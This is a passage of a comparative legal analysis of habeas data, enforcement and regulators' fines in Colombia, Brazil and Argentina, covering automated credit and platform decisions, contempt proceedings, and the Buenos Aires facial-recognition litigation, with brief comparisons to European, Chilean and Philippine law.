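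In 2025 another panel ruled the other way, holding that a credit database that gives other companies a person's registration and payment details without consent causes moral damage that the person need not prove. According to da Silva and colleagues, quite a few decisions in other courts already follow this view, but they are a minority. In November 2025 a third group of STJ judges again required proof of damage. The next month the STJ selected two appeals to settle a related question, whether credit databases may share or sell non-sensitive data without telling people or asking for their consent.

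If a bureau sold the refused borrower's address and phone number to a lender, she might receive damages automatically under one line of cases and nothing under the other. This difference matters more to her than any average success rate, because an average across both lines would not describe the outcomes under either.

Even a perfect count of the 5,555 judgments would leave out the people who settled. A bank that corrects an entry after receiving the lawsuit usually avoids a judgment that discusses the LGPD, so the case is missing from the sample. The Brazilian sample is therefore weighted towards disputes in which the company thought it could win or the claimant wanted more money than the company would pay. In Colombia, the ombudsman counts cases that end in such corrections.

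### Habeas data as a class of case

None of this measures how often Brazilians use habeas data itself, because a claim that relies only on the constitution and Law 9.507 may not contain any of the project's search terms. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, has a separate class for habeas data in the standard tables that courts use to register cases. A national count is therefore technically simple if court staff choose the right class.

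The STF, the country's highest court, numbers its habeas data cases in a single sequence. In February 2010 it ruled on an appeal in Habeas Data 90, so it had received about 90 cases in more than twenty years. The national total must be much larger, because most of these actions start in other courts.

Peru does publish such a figure for its Tribunal Constitucional, the country's last court of appeal on constitutional rights. The court's *Ingreso de expedientes* (2025), a monthly table of incoming cases, shows 44 habeas data cases out of 3,452 (1.3%) between January and 2 September 2025, compared with 2,089 amparos. Peruvians also use habeas data to demand public documents unrelated to them personally, so some of the 44 may be closer to Juan Carlos Upegui's request for the CoronApp code than to a dispute over a credit file. The table also covers only cases that reached this court.

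Of the three countries, Argentina has the cases that are hardest to count. Its 23 provinces and the city of Buenos Aires each run their own courts and keep their own statistics, alongside the federal courts. A claim against a national agency goes to a federal judge, while one against a local company may go to a provincial judge. Case headings also vary. *Catania* reached the Supreme Court under the heading of habeas data, but the official heading of *Urteaga*, the country's most famous habeas data case, calls it an amparo, so a count based on headings would miss it.

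Without a total that covers all these courts, it is impossible to tell whether Argentines are suing more or less than they did twenty years ago, how often they win, or why there appear to be no rulings that annul official acts under article 20. Nobody may have tried, people may have tried and lost, or a provincial judge may have annulled one in a ruling that never appeared in a searchable database. Each explanation would call for a different response. Complaints to the AAIP would not answer these questions, because they show only how many people chose the free administrative route, and the AAIP can't annul another agency's decision.

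### How many cases are about an algorithm?

In the Brazilian project, da Silva and colleagues found that article 20, on the review of automated decisions, appears in at least 2% of both first-instance and appeal judgments, so it must appear in roughly 110 or more of the 5,555 judgments. It ranks sixteenth among all the provisions, far behind article 44, which appears in 766.

This is a big change from 2023, when Bentes and colleagues found no significant case law on the article. Most of the cases concern drivers and couriers whose accounts a platform blocked. Courts still disagree, even after the STJ's 2024 ruling on the driver removed by 99. Some hold that a platform can't block someone without allowing a defence or a human review, and order it to reactivate the account and pay damages. Others accept that the block was automated but award damages only if the worker proves that they asked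 for a review. A driver who sues without first asking for a review may therefore lose, as many tutela claimants do when they haven't first sent a written request.

Counting article 20 cases misses many relevant ones, though, because people challenge such decisions under other provisions. In March 2025 a small claims appeals panel in Paraná awarded damages to a truck driver whom a risk management company had kept from picking up loads. The company supplied information to cargo insurers, and someone had told the driver he was blocked because he had been robbed in 2017. The panel required the company to prove that it had acted lawfully, and it couldn't. It had searched for criminal records without a legal basis and passed on false or outdated information about court cases.

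The driver's situation is very close to the refused borrower's. A company he had no contract with kept a file on him, and other companies turned him away because of it. According to the project's summary, the judgment cites provisions on access, correction, purpose and damages, but not article 20.

A driver in Mato Grosso do Sul did worse in December 2024. When he tried to reactivate an old account with a ride-hailing platform, he found that his taxpayer number had been linked for years to a stranger's phone. The platform's facial recognition had detected an irregularity and automatically blocked the account. The judge considered the block a legitimate precaution and rejected the claim for damages because the driver had not proved that the misuse of his data caused him concrete harm. Although a machine clearly made the decision, the judgment cites only article 42. The driver could apply again,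 and the platform could assess his application under its own terms.

Credit scoring is probably the largest group of hidden cases. Article 7, item X, which lets companies process data to protect credit, appears in about 14% of the judgments, or nearly 800. Many of these concern scores or the registers that feed them, but the parties mostly argue about whether a bureau may hold or sell the data. In June 2025 a judge in the state of São Paulo dismissed a claim over a bureau's credit report without having to decide whether the assessment was sound, because the LGPD permits processing for credit protection and the positive credit register does not require consent.

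Colombia's figures can't be broken down in this way because the ombudsman classifies tutelas by right, defendant and place. A welfare claimant challenging her Sisbén group would be counted under petition or due process, against the planning department or a town hall, alongside people complaining about lost paperwork. Reading the judgments would help only if someone had mentioned the software, and claimants who don't know about it can't mention it. In the credit cases from Ibagué and Bucaramanga, people wanted an entry removed, and the scores lenders would calculate from it played no part in the rulings.

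A low number of cases about algorithms is weak evidence that algorithms cause few problems. It may better reflect which automated decisions people can recognize. Drivers know when an app locks them out, and they sue over it, but a loan refusal looks the same to the applicant whether a person or a model produced it.

The records also end too early to show whether winning helped. The woman who complained about WOM got her entry deleted, and a statistician would count her claim as resolved, but the court had no reason to ask whether a lender later approved her for credit.

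## What happens when an order is ignored?

A judge can order a credit bureau to delete an entry, but if the bureau doesn't, the person who won the case has to go back to court to have the order enforced.

### Contempt in Colombia

In Colombia, the claimant returns to the judge who first heard the tutela, who keeps authority over the case until the violation ends. If a public official hasn't complied, the judge tells the official's superior to enforce the order and open disciplinary proceedings. If 48 hours pass without a result, the judge orders disciplinary proceedings against the superior too and takes any other steps the ruling requires, according to a judgment published by the Rama Judicial.

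She can also ask for a contempt proceeding (*desacato*) to punish the disobedience. Under article 52 of *Decreto 2591 de 1991*, the judge can impose up to six months' arrest and a fine of up to 20 monthly minimum wages, about 28.5 million pesos in 2025. A higher court reviews every sanction within three days, and no sanction takes effect until that review is complete. Anyone who disobeys may also face criminal charges.

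The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-367/14* (2014) gives judges ten days to decide a contempt proceeding. They may take longer if they need evidence that takes time to gather, but they must explain the delay in writing. That exception could matter in a dispute over a scoring model, where a judge may need an expert. Some judges take far longer without a good reason. In 2018 a municipal judge in the department of Córdoba took 117 working days over one contempt request, which led to disciplinary proceedings against her.

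A judge can punish someone only after finding that particular person to blame, and that person may not control what the order concerns. A former regional manager of Nueva EPS, a health insurer, held the post for three months in 2025 and signed its replies to tutelas. After courts sanctioned her for contempt, she argued in Corte Suprema de Justicia's *Tutela de 1ª instancia nº. 153890*, a case before Colombia's highest ordinary court, that she'd had no power over the staff or money needed to deliver the treatment judges had ordered. A bank's legal representative could make a similar argument if an outside supplier runs the scoring model. The judge could still enforce the order, because enforcement doesn't require anyone to be at fault.

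Judges sometimes sanction the head of an organisation, but higher courts don't always uphold the sanction. In November 2013 a Medellín judge sentenced the president of Colpensiones, the state pension fund, to five days' arrest and a fine of three minimum wages. The higher court revoked the sanction because the judge had applied the enforcement and contempt procedures in the same decision, according to the text published by the Rama Judicial.

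### How often does contempt work?

The best national figures cover only health tutelas. The Ministerio de Salud's *Informe de tutelas por vulneración del derecho a la salud* (2026) counts contempt proceedings in 38,838 (14%) of the 274,510 tutelas that health bodies reported for 2025. The ministry concludes that defendants obeyed in the other 86% without further pressure.

That conclusion overstates compliance. The total includes 14,589 cases that became moot before judgment and 14,302 whose result nobody reported. Measured against the 245,619 tutelas that judges granted in whole or in part, the contempt rate could be almost 16%. The figures also treat an order as obeyed if the person who won it gave up. The data come from the health bodies themselves, many of which were defendants.

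*Eficacia del incidente de desacato* (Londoño-Toro, Cortés-Nieto and colleagues, 2009) examined what happens after a person asks for contempt. It covered 431 files from Bogotá courts in 2007 and reported results for 428.

| Did the defendant comply? | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 188 | 44% |
| Partly | 54 | 13% |
| No | 129 | 30% |
| Unknown | 57 | 13% |

Judges declared contempt in only 35 of these files, although the defendant never complied in 129. The figure of 35 is uncertain because the study also lists arrests or fines in 71 files. Higher courts overturned the decision in 12 of the 29 files that recorded a review. Tutela claimants don't need a lawyer, but a lawyer made the request in just over half of the files, so enforcing a ruling may cost people more than winning it.

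These results provide little evidence about credit bureaus. About 84% of the files concerned the right of petition, and only one concerned habeas data. Two state pension bodies accounted for 83% of the defendants. The researchers used whatever files the courts gave them and couldn't tell how representative those files were.

Compliance with habeas data orders could be better or worse than compliance with the orders in the Bogotá study. It could be better because deleting an entry costs a bureau almost nothing, whereas some of the public bodies in the study refused to comply, saying they had no money. It could be worse because a borrower may not find out that a bank kept using her old score, whereas a patient knows whether the surgery took place.

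### Daily fines in Brazil and Argentina

Brazil's Law 9.507 of 1997 contains no penalty for disobeying a habeas data order. If the defendant misses the date for handing over or correcting the data, the judge uses the code of civil procedure, usually to impose a daily fine. The fine goes to the claimant, and the judge can raise or lower it. A defendant who disobeys without justification may also face prosecution for disobedience, which carries up to six months' detention.

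The STJ requires the court to notify the defendant personally before the claimant can collect a daily fine. In 2021 it decided that judges in lawsuits over documents should try search and seizure or another form of pressure before imposing a daily fine. Someone suing for the papers behind her credit score may therefore wait longer than someone suing to have an entry deleted.

Judges can also make the defendant prove compliance. In a case against Resolve Juizado, a platform that uses AI to write court petitions, a federal judge in Rio de Janeiro let the service continue but required clear warnings about its limits. According to TozziniFreire Advogados' *Cybernews* (2025), the platform had 30 days to show it had complied or pay 5,000 reais. The bar association brought that case, but a judge could attach the same condition to an order to recalculate a score.

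Argentina enforces orders in much the same way. If the defendant misses the deadline in the judgment, the civil and commercial code lets judges impose escalating fines, payable to the claimant. Judges set the amount according to the defendant's wealth and can cancel it if the defendant complies. Disobeying the order is also a crime, punishable by 15 days to one year in prison.

Enforcing a ruling against the Argentine state is harder than enforcing one against a private company. Under the code, administrative law governs court orders to public authorities, and a 2014 statute rules out "dissuasive" financial penalties against the state and its officials. Judges have disagreed about whether this ban covers fines for ignoring a court order. If it does, a welfare applicant who wins against a ministry has weaker means of enforcing the ruling than a borrower who wins against a credit bureau.

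Neither country seems to publish figures on how often judges impose these fines in habeas data cases. In Argentina, a count could start with the register of habeas data judgments that the AAIP must keep, since courts must send the agency every such judgment.

### Regulators' fines

| Regulator | Highest fine for one breach | In US dollars, at late-2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
| SIC (Colombia) | 2,000 monthly minimum wages | About $750,000 |
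| ANPD (Brazil) | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais | About $9 million |
| AAIP (Argentina) | 100,000 pesos | About $70 |

Argentina set its maximum fine in 2000, when a peso was worth a dollar. Congress hasn't raised it, and inflation has made it negligible. The AAIP can fine a company for several breaches at once, but the total would still be small for a large bank. The agency's power to suspend or close a database is a more serious threat.

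The SIC's best-known recent fine was against Mercado Libre, the region's largest online marketplace. A user complained that the platform had made him register his face, although it could have verified him by phone or email, and had then refused to delete the data. The SIC opened its investigation in 2023, according to *The SIC sanctioned an e-commerce platform for requiring facial recognition*, a summary by the law firm Allende & Brea that doesn't name the company. OlarteMoure's *Sanction for mandatory use of biometrics* doesn't name it either, but appears to cover the same decision, Resolution 16582 of 31 March 2025, and describes it as the SIC's first official position on compulsory biometric checks.

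The fine was a little over 214 million pesos (about $51,750), less than a tenth of the maximum. Mercado Libre's group had revenue of more than $20 billion in 2024. The corrective order probably matters more. Fasecolda (2025), the Colombian insurers' association, reports that the company had to stop requiring biometric data to open or use an account, and offer other ways to log in. One man's complaint therefore changed the rules for every Colombian user, which a tutela over his own data would not normally do.

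It is less clear what happened to the facial data the company had already collected. OECD's *Mercado Libre Fined for Illegal Facial Recognition Requirement in Colombia* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the SIC ordered its deletion. But software generated that summary, and Fasecolda's account of the order doesn't mention deletion.

Companies have a reasonable argument for checking faces. Universidad Externado's *Biometria bajo la lupa* (2025), a report on a webinar about the case, describes identity verification as almost essential to protecting users of online platforms. Several of the Colombian claims over credit records arose because a thief had borrowed in someone else's name, and a face check might have stopped some of those loans. The SIC's order lets a platform keep the check for people who agree to it, but this leaves other routes open to thieves.

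The SIC has applied the same rule to much smaller organisations. In July 2026 it ordered a residential complex to delete its facial recognition data and give residents another way to enter, according to El País' *La SIC ordena a un conjunto residencial eliminar datos de reconocimiento facial* (2026). If a company ignores such an order, the SIC can fine it repeatedly for as long as the breach continues.

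The ANPD can impose much higher fines but rarely has. On 6 November 2025, its public panel showed 63 inspection proceedings and 12 sanction proceedings, with eight of the 12 finished, according to TozziniFreire Advogados. Its first fine, in July 2023, was 14,400 reais, against a small telemarketing company called Telekall. In *Aplicação e Compliance da LGPD*, Ilg, Dalcin and colleagues studied 160 records that a data protection association had gathered by October 2024. Only four involved administrative sanctions, while 61 ended in moral damages. The records aren't a complete count of cases, but they fit the general picture that Brazilians who want a company to pay go to court.

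The ANPD has influence even though it has issued few fines. Its threat of a daily fine was enough to make Meta suspend AI training on Brazilians' posts before the ANPD had finished its investigation.

### Why can't the SIC fine a ministry?

The SIC can fine only private parties and must refer breaches by public bodies to the Procuraduría, as Arango Castrillón explains in *Las obligaciones y sanciones por incumplimiento de la Ley 1581 de 2012*. This makes some sense, since fining a ministry would mostly move public money from one state account to another, and the Procuraduría already disciplines officials.

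But disciplinary proceedings address an official's conduct, so the Procuraduría can suspend or dismiss someone who broke the rules while the system that person bought keeps running. It also has to show individual fault, which is difficult if one office chose a fraud-detection model, another supplied the data and a third acted on the results. And if a public body ignores an SIC order to correct or delete data, the SIC can't fine it for that either.

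Police use of facial recognition could soon test these limits. *La Policía usa Clearview AI, herramienta multada por violar normas* (Herrera Durán, 2026) revealed on 3 December that the Colombian police have contracts to use Clearview AI. Regulators elsewhere have fined this American company, which built its search engine by collecting photographs of faces from the web. The SIC couldn't fine the police for using it. The police would also probably rely on the exception in Law 1581 that leaves databases for national security and defence outside most of its rules.

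The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), itself a public body, has a mixed record. Its internal audit, *Informe auditorías de gestión* (2025), found that it had missed deadlines for answering people's claims about their own data. The SIC's risk log also recorded 120 failures to protect personal data, which the audit linked to law firms abusing the agency's online case search.

Against a state system, a tutela has more force than an SIC order because the judge can threaten the responsible official with arrest. That threat also applies to T-067, which ordered the health ministry to hand over the CoronApp code.

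Brazil's ANPD can't fine public bodies either, but it can warn them, publicise their breaches or block their use of data. In early 2024 it made the INSS announce on its website and app that the INSS had broken the LGPD by failing to tell people about a security incident. Publicity like this embarrasses an agency that depends on public trust, but it doesn't get anyone a new decision on their pension.

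### How can anyone tell that a company complied?

Courts usually start by asking the defendant whether it complied. In a Colombian contempt proceeding, the judge's first order requires the party that should have complied to report whether it did, according to a procedure published by the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which runs the courts. Reports in a tutela count as sworn statements, so lying is risky. But in the Bogotá study by Londoño-Toro and colleagues, defendants in 104 of the 428 files relied on compliance that was only apparent or formal.

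A person can easily check that an entry was deleted from their credit file by requesting a new report from the bureau. It is harder to check that a score was recalculated. In the earlier worked example, deleting the false default cut the borrower's estimated risk from 52.5% to 10.9%. If the bank's new figure is 10.9%, someone has probably rerun the model. If it is still 52.5%, either nobody recalculated it or the default never affected it, and the borrower can't tell which from outside the bank.

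An expert could determine whether the bank updated her score by running its model on her corrected file and comparing the result with the score in its system. This works only if the bank kept the version of the model it used, so a useful order would require the bank to preserve that version. It would also require the bank to record the date of the new score. The order should also cover copies of the old score, since a lender may have bought one from the bureau months earlier.

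Nobody can fully prove that a company has deleted someone's data. An expert can search for the person's identity number in the live database, the backups and the files the company sent to others, but not in a copy the company hasn't disclosed. Regulators sometimes ask for outside evidence. When the SIC ordered Facebook to improve its security in 2019, it wanted an independent specialist to certify the result.

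Compliance is even harder to check when the order covers a trained model. In a 2022 paper, Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed that the same weights can result from training with or without a particular record, so inspecting the weights can't prove that a developer removed it. They concluded that an auditor has to examine the training process. A judge would therefore need logs of which data the developer used and when, and only the developer has those logs.

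Tests that guess whether a record was in the training data can help a regulator check many records, but they give only weak evidence about one person's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test flags 40% of records that are still in the model and 5% of those that aren't. If the borrower thinks there is an even chance that the developer ignored the order, and the test doesn't flag her record, that chance falls only to 39%, because the test misses most records that are still there. A regulator checking 100 people who all asked for deletion would expect about 40 flags if the developer had done nothing and about five if it had obeyed, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance.

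### Companies with no local office

A regulator can stop a foreign company more easily if part of its business happens in the country. World Foundation and Tools for Humanity ran a project, formerly called Worldcoin, that paid people to have their irises scanned. On 3 October 2025 the SIC ordered them to permanently stop processing sensitive data in Colombia. It rejected their appeal on 18 June 2026, and no further appeal within the SIC is possible, according to Radio Santa Fe's *SuperIndustria confirma cierre definitivo en Colombia de World Foundation* (2026). *SIC dejó en firme el cierre de Worldcoin y Tools for Humanity* (Zapata Quinchía, 2026) reports that the SIC also ordered them to delete everything they had collected.

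Officials can see whether a scanning centre in Bogotá has closed, but not whether data held abroad still exist. The project makes this harder to check by splitting the codes derived from people's irises into encrypted fragments held by several organisations.

Large corporate groups may also dispute which of their companies is responsible. The SIC avoided this in January 2019 by addressing its security orders to Facebook's American, Irish and Colombian companies together (Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, *Resolución número 12192 de 2020*, 2020). The case was still open in April 2020, when the SIC issued that resolution, even though Facebook had a Colombian subsidiary.

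Clearview has no office in the European Union and denies that the GDPR applies to it. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024, and they don't seem to have collected any of it. Going to court in the United States wouldn't help them much. Most states have laws for enforcing foreign judgments that award money, but these laws exclude fines and penalties, and an order to delete data isn't a money judgment. A Colombian or Argentine regulator would face the same obstacles.

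Brazil's Supreme Federal Court put pressure on X even after the company left the country in a dispute over blocking social media accounts. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 after defying orders from one of the court's judges, Alexandre de Moraes. He told the company to name a legal representative, and when it didn't, he ordered internet providers to block the whole network from 30 August. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, another company controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk. X then appointed a representative, blocked the social media accounts and paid 28.6 million reais in fines, and service resumed on 8 October.

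The pressure on X worked because it wanted its Brazilian users back and a connected company had money in Brazil. But blocking X also cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. A judge hearing one borrower's complaint about a chatbot could hardly justify doing the same.

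## Is an individual remedy enough, and would it work elsewhere?

Habeas data works only when somebody complains, and people seldom complain about a system they don't know exists. In *Towards Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector in Latin America* (2024), González Mejía and Chan Chan studied the rules in five countries, including Argentina, Brazil and Colombia, and found that the concept of algorithmic transparency was absent from the region's regulations. Colombia has since improved with the CoronApp ruling and Joint Directive 007, but those mainly bind public bodies, so a borrower refused by a private lender may still not know that a model scored her.

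### What one person's file can't show

In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, the technology law scholars Edwards and Veale (2018) make the best-known case against relying on individual rights. They argue that such rights put too much of the work on the person harmed. Requests for access to personal data take time and persistence, and the people who use them well are mainly journalists and insiders who know how a company organises its records. Edwards and Veale expected even fewer people to use a right to an explanation.

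The evidence is European, and a tutela is easier to use than most European procedures. Colombians file thousands of habeas data tutelas a year, but the ones from Ibagué and Bucaramanga were about debts, not scores.

A bigger problem is that an accurate file and a truthful explanation can fail to reveal that a model is biased. Edwards and Veale point out that developers rarely write bias into a system on purpose, and that it may become visible only when someone looks at all the users together. A habeas data claim gets the borrower only her own file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank refuses 30% of applicants from one neighbourhood and 20% from another where people are equally likely to repay. If 100 applicants from each pooled their results, a bank that treated both groups alike would still produce a gap that large by chance about one time in ten. With 500 from each, that would happen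 less than once in a thousand times.

A rule that is too crude can also harm a group. In comments published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Clarice Tavares of the Brazilian research centre InternetLab describes Emergency Aid, Brazil's pandemic cash transfer. The government had no human decision or appeal procedure for automated refusals, which harmed people with inconsistent registry entries most. Each of them could have corrected their own entry, but changing the rule that treated an inconsistency as a reason to refuse would have helped them all at once.

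Edwards and Veale also worry that an explanation often comes after the decision has caused harm. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that is too hard to use gives the impression that the problem has been dealt with. They compare such a right to privacy policies, which people accept without reading and which mostly protect the company. Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights but give more attention to impact assessments before launch, judicial review, and agencies that act on users' behalf.

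### Why keep individual claims?

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend individual claims in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). American proposals for regulating AI had concentrated on system-wide rules. Kaminski and Urban want to add a right to contest decisions, based on the older idea that people are owed a hearing. They also think the design of the right matters. A law can set fixed steps and deadlines or leave the procedure vague, and it can specify grounds on which a challenge must succeed or guarantee only a chance to be heard.

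Habeas data works well when the file is wrong, because the deadlines are a matter of days and false entries must be removed. When the complaint is about the model, the procedure is still fast, but usually no rule entitles the claimant to win.

One person's claim can also change a whole system. After Juan Carlos Upegui asked for the code of one app, the Corte Constitucional ordered guidelines for every public body in Colombia. One Mercado Libre user's complaint to the SIC ended compulsory face registration for all Colombian users.

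Claims also produce evidence that nobody would otherwise have. The tutelas in Ibagué and Bucaramanga showed that two credit bureaus count the eight-year limit on unpaid debts differently, a discrepancy that a regulator could follow up. Claimants also don't need a regulator to agree that their case is worth pursuing. This matters in Argentina, where the AAIP's maximum fine is worth about $70, and in Colombia, where the SIC can't fine a ministry.

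Individual claims are a weak way to set precedents because the defendant can often end a case by giving the claimant what they asked for. The phone company WOM removed a disputed debt two days after the judge admitted the case, which ended that part of the claim. A bank worried about its scoring model could do the same with every borrower who sues, and few borrowers would then continue. An organisation has more reason to continue, as a case in Buenos Aires shows.

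### The Buenos Aires facial recognition case

On 25 April 2019, the city of Buenos Aires switched on a system to find fugitives. Its cameras compared the faces of passers-by with photographs of people on CONARC, the national register of people wanted by the courts. The photographs came from RENAPER, the national identity registry.

The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), an association of lawyers and technology specialists, first requested information about the system. It got a partial answer, sued for the rest, and in 2020 filed an amparo to have the system declared unconstitutional. Two residents joined as claimants, followed by the Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales (CELS), a human rights organisation. The city objected that none of them had a particular interest in the matter and that the harm was hypothetical. ODIA answered that the same act affected everyone who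 walked past the cameras, so one judgment should cover them all.

CELS cited city figures showing that the system had led to 1,648 people being brought before the courts and to 141 wrongful detentions, or about 8% of the total. ODIA compared the 1,648 people with 3,059 alerts and calculated that the system was right only 54% of the time. That figure is unreliable, because the two counts stop on different dates and an alert without an arrest isn't necessarily an error. The city blamed the mistakes on bad entries in the courts' register and claimed there had been none since it adjusted the system in September 2019.

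The case depended on what the city's own records contained. In November 2021 the court inspected the police monitoring centre and questioned officials. In April 2022 the judge had the airport security police seize the system's data for expert examination. The results appear in the first-instance judgment, Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 4's *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2022).

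| The city's account | What the expert found |
|---|---|
| The system searched only for people on the register of fugitives | 8,045 of the 40,689 people loaded into it were not in the register's files |
| RENAPER sent the city no biometric data | RENAPER had sent face images, and the city's queries covered 7,087,359 people |
| Nobody could add people by hand | Someone had loaded people manually, including under the label "INTERPOL" |
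| The system was off from April 2020 | There were signs of occasional use until 12 December 2020 |

Somebody had also permanently deleted 356 people's records by hand, so nobody can now find out why the system was searching for them. The judge noted that none of the 17 accounts with administrator powers could be tied to a real person.

The judgment gives a higher figure, 15,459, for people searched for without a court's request. The judge added the 8,045 to 7,414 mismatches in a separate file, but the same person could be in both. Some of them may have been on the register until a court lifted the warrant. Even 8,045 is about one in five of the people loaded.

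Habeas data would have been a poor way to discover any of this. A resident who thought to ask could have found out whether the city had requested her photograph, but she would have learned nothing about the other seven million people. ODIA and the others needed a judge who could look at the whole database.

Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the system on 11 April 2022, and in July the city's highest court removed him from the case at the city's request, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). Another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled for the claimants on 7 September. She declared the system's launch unconstitutional because the city had ignored the legal safeguards, and annulled everything the security ministry had done with it without a verifiable court order. The city could restart the system only once the two oversight bodies, a commission of the city legislature and the city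 ombudsman, were working properly.

Both sides appealed. In *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2023), the appeal court (Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC) kept Liberatori's conditions and added two. The software had to be tested for whether it affected people differently according to their personal characteristics, and the city had to inform residents through its neighbourhood security forums and consider their comments.

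The judges refused to ban the system outright. They considered a ban premature because the system had never operated with all the safeguards the law required. The two residents had asked how many more people would have disappeared if the last dictatorship had owned such a tool. The judges rejected the comparison because elected bodies had adopted the system. That is a fair point about who adopted it, but the controls those bodies had created were not restraining the ministry when it ran the searches.

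Testing the software was the hardest condition to meet. The city had told the court that it bought only a licence and had no access to the source code. ODIA's president, Tomás Pomar, told EFF that the manufacturer still refused to show its datasets after the claimants won. In February 2024 a court kept the system off because there was no agreement on how to audit it, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*.

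Abel (2026), in *Controles al reconocimiento facial*, reports that by October 2026 the courts had lifted the suspension on condition that someone can audit the system. The parties have not settled what kind of audit this will be. The simplest would compare the software's inputs with its outputs, and the most thorough would test each module separately. The supplier is not allowed to train its own AI on footage from the city's cameras. The city now wants a different supplier, reportedly Clearview AI, and would have judges request each search instead of copying the register automatically.

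The claimants kept the system off the streets for about four years and forced the city to change how it would work. They have not yet learned whether it was biased, which was one of their main complaints. The rulings also bind only the city. *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) reports that similar systems were advancing in several provinces by the end of 2025. Perfil's *La vigilancia de Javier Milei y Jorge Macri* (2026) reports that the national and city governments have both expanded their surveillance with drones, cameras, facial recognition and tracking software.

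### Can people bring habeas data together?

**Argentina** has the clearest route to a collective remedy, although it is through amparo rather than habeas data. The second paragraph of article 43 of the constitution lets the ombudsman and registered associations bring an amparo over collective rights, and ODIA relied on it. The habeas data paragraph refers only to a person's own data. In *Halabi* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a single lawyer to win a ruling for all telephone and internet users against a law that let the state monitor their communications. The court required a common cause, a claim focused on the effects everyone shared, and a showing that separate lawsuits would not be practical. A bank's use of postcodes in its scoring model might qualify because one model affects every applicant, but thousands of unrelated errors in credit files probably wouldn't.

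Brazil treats habeas data as a personal action. The constitution creates a collective version of the *mandado de segurança*, a writ against unlawful official acts, but not of habeas data, so collective cases use other procedures. Article 22 of the LGPD lets people defend their data rights in court individually or collectively, and prosecutors, public defenders and associations can bring a public civil action. In 2018 the consumer group Idec brought one against ViaQuatro, which runs a São Paulo metro line and had installed cameras that estimated the age, sex and emotions of passengers looking at advertisements. In 2023 the state appeals court raised the damages to 500,000 reais.

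**Colombia** has no collective tutela as such, but several people can file together, as the four women did over CoronApp. The Corte Constitucional can also extend a ruling to others in the same situation. In T-323, it similarly applied its rules on AI to judicial proceedings in general. Associations can bring a popular action to protect collective rights, and groups of at least 20 people can sue together for damages. The statute lists consumer rights as collective rights but doesn't mention personal data, so a claim against a bank would fit better than one against a ministry.

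In all three countries, then, the fast individual action is separate from the collective one. The borrower can get her own file in days or weeks, but challenging the model requires an organisation willing to pursue the case for years.

### Explanation rights in Europe

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when AI only assists a decision. It applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must also significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. So the bank couldn't avoid this duty by having a loan officer sign, and the borrower wouldn't need the *SCHUFA* ruling. But article 86 gives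 her no right to a new decision.

She may also have to wait some time before she could use it. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in early 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament both backed postponing the rules for this type of high-risk system until 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the provisions that define such systems but not article 86 itself, so one could argue that the right already formally exists, though it would be hard to enforce until the definition it depends on is in force.

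France went further for government decisions. Edwards and Veale describe a 2016 law that requires agencies to tell people, on request, how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, what data it processed and the source of that data. Agencies must also disclose the parameters and, where appropriate, the weights applied to the person's case. None of the three Latin American countries expressly gives people a right to the weights. The French law doesn't cover banks. Edwards and Veale also accept that weights are sometimes useless, for instance when the inputs don't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

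### Chile's new law

Chile's Law 21.719 was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, so there are no rulings under it yet. Its article 8 bis gives people a right to object to, and not be subject to, decisions that are based on automated processing and have legal or significant effects. It has exceptions for contracts, consent and legal authorisation, much like article 22 of the GDPR.

Two differences in the Chilean text would help the people in this story. It omits the word "solely", so a claimant can argue that it covers a decision an official signed after seeing a score. The right to an explanation, human intervention and review also applies even under the exceptions. Colombia's failed 2025 bill would not have gone that far.

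In *Intervención, supervisión y control humano en las decisiones automatizadas*, Azuaje Pirela, Coddou Mc Manus and colleagues (2025) compare the Chilean and European rules and are cautious about human intervention in general. They observe that laws keep repeating terms like "human intervention" without making clear what they involve. That criticism also applies to article 8 bis, since a reviewer who only confirms the score would technically have intervened.

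In Chile, people can complain to a new data protection agency after the company has had 30 days to answer, a deadline the company can extend once by another 30 days. This is slower than a tutela, but the agency can examine a company's practices as a whole and impose fines far higher than Argentina's.

### The Philippine writ

The Philippines is the best test of whether habeas data can work outside Latin America, because its Supreme Court deliberately borrowed the remedy from there. The court created the writ through a rule that took effect on 2 February 2008, in response to killings and disappearances that habeas corpus had failed to deal with. Officials could defeat habeas corpus simply by denying that they held the missing person.

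The rule shares several features with Latin American habeas data. It covers private parties that gather or store data about a person, exempts poor claimants from filing fees, and normally requires the defendant to answer within five working days. The judge can order erroneous data corrected or destroyed.

However, the claimant must show that someone has violated or threatened their privacy in a way that affects their life, liberty or security. The Supreme Court's decisions show how much that condition matters:

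| Case | What the claimant wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Manila Electric Company v. Lim* (2010) | An employee wanted the reports behind her transfer after an anonymous threat | Refused, because the dispute was about her job |
| *Roxas v. Macapagal-Arroyo* (2010) | An abducted activist wanted records about her destroyed | Refused, for lack of proof that the officials she sued held any |
| *Rodriguez v. Macapagal-Arroyo* (2011) | An abducted farmers' organiser wanted protection from the military | Granted |
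| *Gamboa v. Chan* (2012) | A mayor wanted her name off a police list of politicians with private armies | Refused, because the state's interest in disbanding such armies prevailed |
| *Vivares v. St. Theresa's College* (2014) | Parents wanted a school to surrender students' Facebook photos | Refused, because the students had not shown that they kept the photos private |

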